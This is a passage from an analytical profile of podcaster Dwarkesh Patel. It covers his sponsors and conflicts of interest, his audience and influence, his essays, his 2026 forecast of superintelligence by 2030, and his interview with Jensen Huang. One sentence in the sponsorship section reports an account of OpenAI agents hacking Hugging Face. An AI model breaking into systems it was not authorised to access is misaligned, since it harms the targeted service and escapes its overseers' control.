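After the early grants, Patel first saw that the show could be a real business while selling advertising for the April 2024 Zuckerberg interview. His business bank account was at minus 23 cents after the recording. The advertising money would let him hire at least one full-time editor.

Patel sells 60-second advertisements, which he writes anew for each episode and reads himself. The podcast's *Sponsor the podcast* page also lists a place in the newsletter and a guarantee that no competitor of the sponsor will advertise during the partnership. In 2024 each advertisement took him at least a day, including the negotiation, the script, the sponsor's feedback and often a second recording. An earlier version of the page quotes Kian Sadeghi, the head of the genetic testing company Nucleus Genomics, as saying that Patel studied the company's science and went through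 several rounds of revision for a one-minute advertisement.

Each of the ten interviews released between 11 August and 27 November 2026 had three advertisements. At the 2024 rate, making them would take more than three days of work per episode, though Grok Bot now handles some of the animation.

Sponsors pay to reach a small, valuable audience. In a June 2024 survey of about 660 listeners, 45% worked in AI and 18% controlled a yearly budget of more than $1 million. Patel tells sponsors that he recruited the respondents through his Twitter account, so they may well be more involved in technology than the audience as a whole.

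Patel has also considered relying more on paid subscriptions. In 2024 he reasoned that if sponsors valued his audience so highly, he might do better to spend the time making extra material for subscribers, even if it earned less at first. The 2026 episode notes mention bonus episodes, but the main interviews and transcripts are free. The sales page lists no prices, and in 2024 he wrote only that advertising was "becoming quite lucrative". Without a revenue figure, outsiders cannot tell how much he depends on any one sponsor.

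### Sponsors, investments and conflicts of interest

Several sponsors do business with the companies whose leaders and researchers Patel interviews, and others are AI companies themselves.

| Sponsor | Connection to AI labs | Example of an advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Turing | Improves trained models for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google | Branwen, November 2024 |
| Scale AI | Sells training data to Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI | March 2025 |
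| Google | Owns Google DeepMind | Sutskever, November 2025 |
| Cursor | Makes AI coding tools and belongs to SpaceX, which released the Grok 4.5 model with it | Ryan Greenblatt, August 2026 |
| xAI (Grok Bot) | Is an AI lab | Noam Brown, September 2026 |
| WorkOS | Sells login and security software to OpenAI and Anthropic | Kokotajlo and Erdil, November 2026 |

The Scale AI entry comes from the episode notes on Play Podcasts, and the Cursor entry from the notes listed with Dwarkesh Podcast's *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Musk was a guest in February 2026, and those notes also show that all six interviews between 11 August and 1 October had an advertisement from one of his companies, for either Grok Bot or Cursor. One of the six was Ajeya Cotra's account of how agents from OpenAI, a direct competitor, had hacked Hugging Face.

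Patel says he accepts only sponsors he thinks are great and refuses most companies that approach him. He spends time investigating them, and Alberto Rizzoli, the head of one former sponsor, called him "picky on endorsements". His selectiveness protects listeners from bad products, but neither the 2024 update nor the sales page has a rule against taking money from a guest's company, its suppliers or its competitors.

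Patel's advertisements can also resemble his journalism. In August 2026 he told listeners that he had compared Grok 4.5 with models from Anthropic and OpenAI on questions of AI governance, and that it gave much the same answers more quickly, briefly and cheaply. One of the three companies whose models he compared had helped pay for the advertising slot. In a June advertisement in the podcast's notes, he promoted a blackboard lecture that a Cursor researcher had given him, in the same format as his own episodes.

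Patel's longest-running ties are harder to classify. Jane Street, a trading firm that has sponsored him since at least 2024, hosts a filmed conversation between him and Ron Minsky, who helps run its technology group. In *Noam Brown* (2026), Patel advertised a debate on the intelligence explosion that Jane Street was holding that October, with Kokotajlo and Erdil on the panel. He had them on his show the month after. Stripe has also been a long-term sponsor. Its publishing arm produced *The Scaling Era*, and Collison has been a guest. The sales page quotes praise from Collison, Zuckerberg, Nadella and other guests, which gives Patel a commercial reason to stay on good terms with them.

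Patel has disclosed some investments in guests' companies. In the notes for Pope's May 2026 lecture, he disclosed that he is an angel investor in MatX, which means he invested his own money at an early stage. He made a similar disclosure in August 2025 about NewLimit, the company of the ageing researcher Jacob Kimmel. Listeners can take these investments into account, but Patel still stands to gain if an appearance on his show helps the company.

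Patel said in 2025 that he had put the money from the Zuckerberg advertisements straight into Nvidia. In April 2026 he interviewed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about competition from other chips. Five weeks later he disclosed a stake in MatX, which hopes to compete with Nvidia. It is unclear whether he held either investment at the time of the interview. None of this shows that a sponsor or an investment has changed what he asks, but he makes money from companies that sell to the AI industry, and much of his show is about how large that industry will become.

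## Audience, influence and criticism

Sponsors pay to reach the kind of people who listen to the show, and Patel has said more about who his listeners are than how many he has. He recalled having a few hundred around the time he graduated. In 2024 Mercury reported that his first interview with Sutskever had passed half a million views on YouTube. In December 2025 Patel wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast website that "there's millions of people who are into this stuff".

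These figures measure different things. The first is a recollection of the total audience, the second counts plays of one video with a famous guest, and the third comes from a Thanksgiving message. Patel may have meant regular listeners or everyone who had ever enjoyed a clip, a large difference for a show that owes at least half its growth to short videos. None of the figures shows how many subscribers the show has or how many downloads a typical episode gets. The audience clearly grew enormously, but its current size is uncertain.

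Journalists have mostly written about Patel's standing among people who work on AI or worry about it. In March 2024 The New Yorker compared the show's place among people who fear AI with that of *The Joe Rogan Experience* among jiu-jitsu fans. TIME called Patel's podcast vital listening for people working on AI. The Economist described him in April 2025 as Silicon Valley's favourite podcaster. TRIGGERnometry's *Guest Spotlight* (2026) repeated that description when he appeared on the show. The New York Times profiled him in April 2026.

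### Who listens and who acts

Mercury's profile also claimed, without giving a date or committee, that the 2023 interview with Amodei is part of the congressional record. Amodei testified at a Senate hearing on 25 July 2023, but Patel didn't release the episode until two weeks later. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2023) lists only one miscellaneous submission, a Wall Street Journal article about the workers who clean up ChatGPT. The claim may still be true, since a member of Congress could have submitted the interview to a later hearing, but that would show only that somebody in Congress thought it worth filing.

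Mowshowitz has written at length about the episodes with Karpathy, Musk, Amodei, Huang and Christiano, summarising the main points in order and putting his own comments under them. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, he called the conversation "interesting throughout" but frustrating in much the same places as other recent interviews on the show.

Other writers cite the episodes. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) described the views of people who expect superintelligence soon and linked to Patel's interviews with Ryan Greenblatt and Christiano as statements of those views.

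All of this shows that well-informed people pay attention to Patel, but there are only a few examples of them doing anything differently as a result. Patel told Mercury that the president of the Naval War College called Sarah Paine's first interview the biggest media event in the college's history. The economics blogger Noah Smith interviewed Paine because he had liked the episode.

The clearest example of the podcast's influence is a fundraiser for charities that oppose factory farming. In August 2025 Patel asked his listeners to give to these charities and promised to match up to $250,000 of their donations. Together they raised more than $2 million, with Patrick Collison and Smith among the donors. Evidence that an interview changed a decision at an AI lab or in a government is much harder to find.

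*The Scaling Era*, which Patel wrote with Gavin Leech and published in July 2025, collects excerpts from interviews with Amodei, Hassabis, Zuckerberg, Aschenbrenner and others. They discuss how labs train models, what the data centres cost and how AI might affect business, science and war. Aschenbrenner imagines a country with a slight lead in AI using small drones to destroy its enemy's nuclear submarines. Discussing alignment and attempts to understand what happens inside a model, Amodei admits that "we really have very little idea what we're talking about".

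The Wall Street Journal reviewed the book that September together with another book on AI, and American Affairs reviewed it in February 2026 under the title *Between Hype and History*. The book is a useful record of what the people building AI believed before they knew how it would turn out. Its main limitation is its reliance on these people, many of whom had careers or fortunes that depended on the technology.

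### From interviewer to essayist

Patel was publishing his own arguments about AI well before he explained why he did so. At the end of his essay "Will scaling work?", he wrote that his day job was podcasting and that the people who could write a better post were unable to, because of confidentiality or because they had more valuable things to do. According to Mercury, Collison referred to the essay, and Emmett Shear, who had briefly run OpenAI, recommended it.

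Patel explained his reasons more fully in a December 2025 post on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, where he said he wanted essays to become a main part of his work. One reason was that writing helps his interviews. He compared interviewing to tennis, saying that nobody sees how good Roger Federer is by watching him hit a ball against a wall.

Another was that people at the labs could say less and less. But he did not think outsiders were missing much. In his view, the labs' researchers and chief executives were only a couple of months ahead of everyone else, and knew nothing that would by itself persuade an outsider to expect AGI by 2027. He thought an outsider might well do better on the larger questions about AI's effects, because the people at the labs were busy running companies.

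He had also begun to doubt that interviews taught anyone much. Some of the questions that interested him most required knowledge of several fields and hours or days of work, so no guest could answer them on the spot. He kept asking himself what he had learned from an interview. If he had learned very little after more than a week of research and hours of conversation, he wondered, "what hope is there for the audience?" In 2024 he had told Mercury that a podcast was really meant for him to learn from the guest, and "only incidentally for the audience". By the end of 2025 he was no longer sure that even he reliably learned from it. One reader suggested that he argue with guests over several emails and condense the exchange into an essay.

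Patel's most popular essay, "Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner", came out on 2 June 2025. He wrote it in an afternoon to explain why the scripts he had built on language models had not helped his business. He attributed this to a lack of continual learning, the ability of a model to keep learning from experience after its training. A new video editor makes mistakes, hears what was wrong and gradually learns what the boss likes. A model that cannot do this may start out very capable but be no better six months later, so it is hard to trust with a whole job. Patel concluded that AGI was further off than many people in San Francisco thought.

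The essay came first in a later list of the Dwarkesh Podcast website's top posts, with 1,454 likes. Karpathy's interview had 339, though people can watch the interviews without visiting the site. Patel was surprised to find that he had described at least part of what Sutskever's company was working on. Hassabis and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, both later called continual learning a major bottleneck. Patel acknowledged that he could not know whether either had read him, so their comments are better evidence that he had spotted a real problem than that he had influenced them.

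Patel kept returning to continual learning. Mowshowitz joked in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* that it was time for the topic, since this was a Patel podcast about AI.

Patel had a second reason to be cautious in 2025. In July he told Limitless, another technology podcast, that the labs could not keep quadrupling their use of computing power every year, because by 2028, or 2030 at the latest, there would not be enough energy to train the next models. If AGI had not arrived by then, he said, progress would have to depend much more on better methods. In May 2026 he still described himself on TRIGGERnometry as a sceptic by Silicon Valley's standards, who expected the great change in five or ten years, though he admitted that progress had been fast.

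### Superintelligence by 2030

On 13 November 2026, Patel published *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* on the Dwarkesh Podcast website. He wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away, but he now expected it by 2030 and thought it could plausibly come in 2027. He defined superintelligence as AIs at least as good as the best human experts in every field, a slightly less demanding definition than the usual one.

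In his forecast, AIs first match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or possibly a couple of months, and then build better AIs in a process of recursive self-improvement. Patel thought this would compress so many years of progress into one that superintelligence would follow soon afterwards.

He said that debates on and off the show had influenced him, but less than AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, but in 2025 they could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 OpenAI's system solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. In his first interview with Amodei, Patel had asked why language models, which know so much about so many fields, did not connect ideas and make discoveries, as they were now doing in mathematics.

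The philosopher Toby Ord had pointed out that AI was automating proofs, but that there was very little evidence it could ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel accepted this but argued that it mattered less in AI research. Mathematicians prove things partly to understand them, so working through a long list of minor conjectures has limited value. An AI lab mainly wants to know whether a new method makes training cheaper or the model smarter, and it can use a method that works without understanding why. Persistent trial and error, combined with ideas from neighbouring fields, could therefore advance AI research a great deal.

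Patel's example was the transformer, published in 2017. His friend Sholto Douglas believed that researchers could have invented it two years earlier, because many had already seen the promise of attention, its central mechanism. On this view, a tireless AI could find such inventions sooner by combining existing ideas.

He also cited evidence that AI was speeding up work inside the labs. METR spent three months at Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year before, and that its use of AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic reported in September that its model Claude was leading more than 26% of its research and development work, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the 10% of researchers who used AI most increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000 over the summer. METR's finding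 is the strongest evidence because it comes from outside the companies and measures progress. The OpenAI figure measures how much researchers used the agents, not how much faster they worked.

The essay drew many objections, and Patel answered some of them in a recorded discussion with Max Farrens on 24 November. One reader, who used AI at work every day, said it was far less capable than Patel suggested. Patel largely agreed about current models. He had been making that argument himself for a year and a half, and still thought AI was worse than people at almost everything. But he expected AI researchers to make as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, and the resulting models to have the general abilities that current ones lack. He still held his 2025 view of what was wrong with the models, but had changed his mind about how quickly AI itself could fix it.

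Cindy Wu argued that an AI can improve its score on a measure only after somebody has defined the measure, and that most of the work of building AGI is turning a vague goal into one the AI cannot cheat on. She said this work also takes data. Patel replied that good measures already exist. Labs can test how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 can work out general relativity. He also said that the public data collections used to train models had improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic text. Human researchers do that work without being experts in other fields, so an AI could presumably do it too.

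Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, disputed the second step of the forecast. The essay replied to the AI Futures Project rather than to Patel, but both relied on the METR report. Tadepalli argued that METR had found evidence about automating AI research but none about what comes next. An AI that beats every AI researcher might still struggle to become an expert doctor or manager, because it would need data from outside the lab. Tadepalli also thought that more computing power for experiments probably explained much of Anthropic's acceleration.

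Patel's best answer is that AI methods tend to spread to new tasks. Researchers built the transformer for translation, and it also proved good at writing text and making images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and the models became useful elsewhere. These examples are evidence for his second step, but they do not show how fast methods will spread.

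Mowshowitz had the opposite complaint about the wave of new forecasts. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving, so people who changed their minds after METR's report should have done so months earlier. He also worried that some people were now overreacting. He put the chance that AI would be able to take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

### Are the interviews too friendly?

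Patel has made it easier for listeners to see where he disagrees with his guests by giving his own forecasts. An older criticism is that he does not challenge them enough. When TIME put him on its 2024 list, it reported that some people found podcasts like his too friendly to technology leaders, who could give meandering answers without facing the combative questions the mainstream press might ask. Patel said he aimed to produce "the highest quality intellectual content out there".

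A reasonable case for his approach is that a guest who expects a fight may prepare safe answers and repeat them. A well-informed host with two hours can return to a point several times and can tell when an answer does not fit the facts, though whether this works depends on how the host uses the time.

Patel's interview with Huang in April 2026 is a good test because Nvidia had so much money at stake. In *Jensen Huang*, Patel spent more than 37 minutes on whether the United States should let Nvidia sell AI chips to China. He said he did not know what he thought, but liked to argue against his guests. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic was holding back because it had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. American companies were using the delay to repair them. Patel argued that more chips would help Chinese labs build such a model sooner and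 run many more copies of it.

Huang replied that China already had plenty of chips, energy and researchers. He said that if Nvidia stayed out, Huawei would take the market and developers around the world would start building on Chinese technology. Patel saw a tension between Huang's apparent claims that Nvidia would beat Huawei because its chips were much better and that China would manage just as well without them. Huang answered that people buy the worse product when they cannot get the better one. When Patel pressed him on what better chips would mean for Chinese AI, he said that "of course we're going to send them compute", and that America would benefit too.

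Patel then asked Huang to acknowledge that this had a potential downside. Huang instead named the downside of giving up the market, and Patel argued about that. Patel never got a straight answer, but a careful listener could tell which question Huang was avoiding. Huang called Patel's comparison of chips with enriched uranium "a lousy analogy" and the extremes in his argument "childish". When Patel offered to change the subject, Huang told him not to, because he was enjoying the discussion.

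Patel's patience also led Huang to admit a mistake earlier in the interview. Patel asked why Anthropic had turned to Google's AI chips, known as TPUs, if Nvidia's were better value. Huang eventually conceded that he had not understood that a company like Anthropic needed billions of dollars from its suppliers. Google and Amazon had invested, while Nvidia had not.

Patel did not press Huang on other claims. Huang said that no shortage in the chip supply chain would last more than two or three years. Patel said that other guests had told him the opposite, but that he lacked the technical knowledge to judge. Huang replied that Patel was talking to the expert, and Patel agreed and moved on, although Huang had a strong interest in the answer. Huang also said that all the growth in TPUs came from Anthropic, just after Patel had noted that Google does most of its own computing on them. Patel brought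 up OpenAI's deals instead of questioning the claim.

Patel also missed a chance in the argument about China, where he was trying to show that the country was short of computing power. Huang said that the United States had 100 times more computing power than anywhere else, which is difficult to reconcile with his claim that China had all it needed, but Patel did not use the figure. Mistakes like these are easier to catch in writing. Mowshowitz warned readers at the start of *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* that Huang was promoting his own business. One of the episode's sponsors, the cloud company Crusoe, rents out Nvidia's chips, and Patel named it when he asked which customers get the chips when they are scarce.

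Two months before, Patel had interviewed Amodei, who supports restricting chip sales to China. Patel argued the other side, asking why China and America could not both have what Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He opened gently by asking what had changed most since they last spoke. But one chapter heading is a pointed question about Amodei's forecasts: if AGI is imminent, why not buy more computing power? They spent another 32 minutes on how AI labs would ever make a profit.

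The choice of subjects is more open to criticism than the tone. Alignment, which took up about 38 minutes of the 2023 interview with Amodei, does not appear in any of the seven chapter headings, though it may have been discussed under one of them. The one chapter on regulation is about whether rules will destroy the benefits of AGI, which is the question a technology company would probably prefer.
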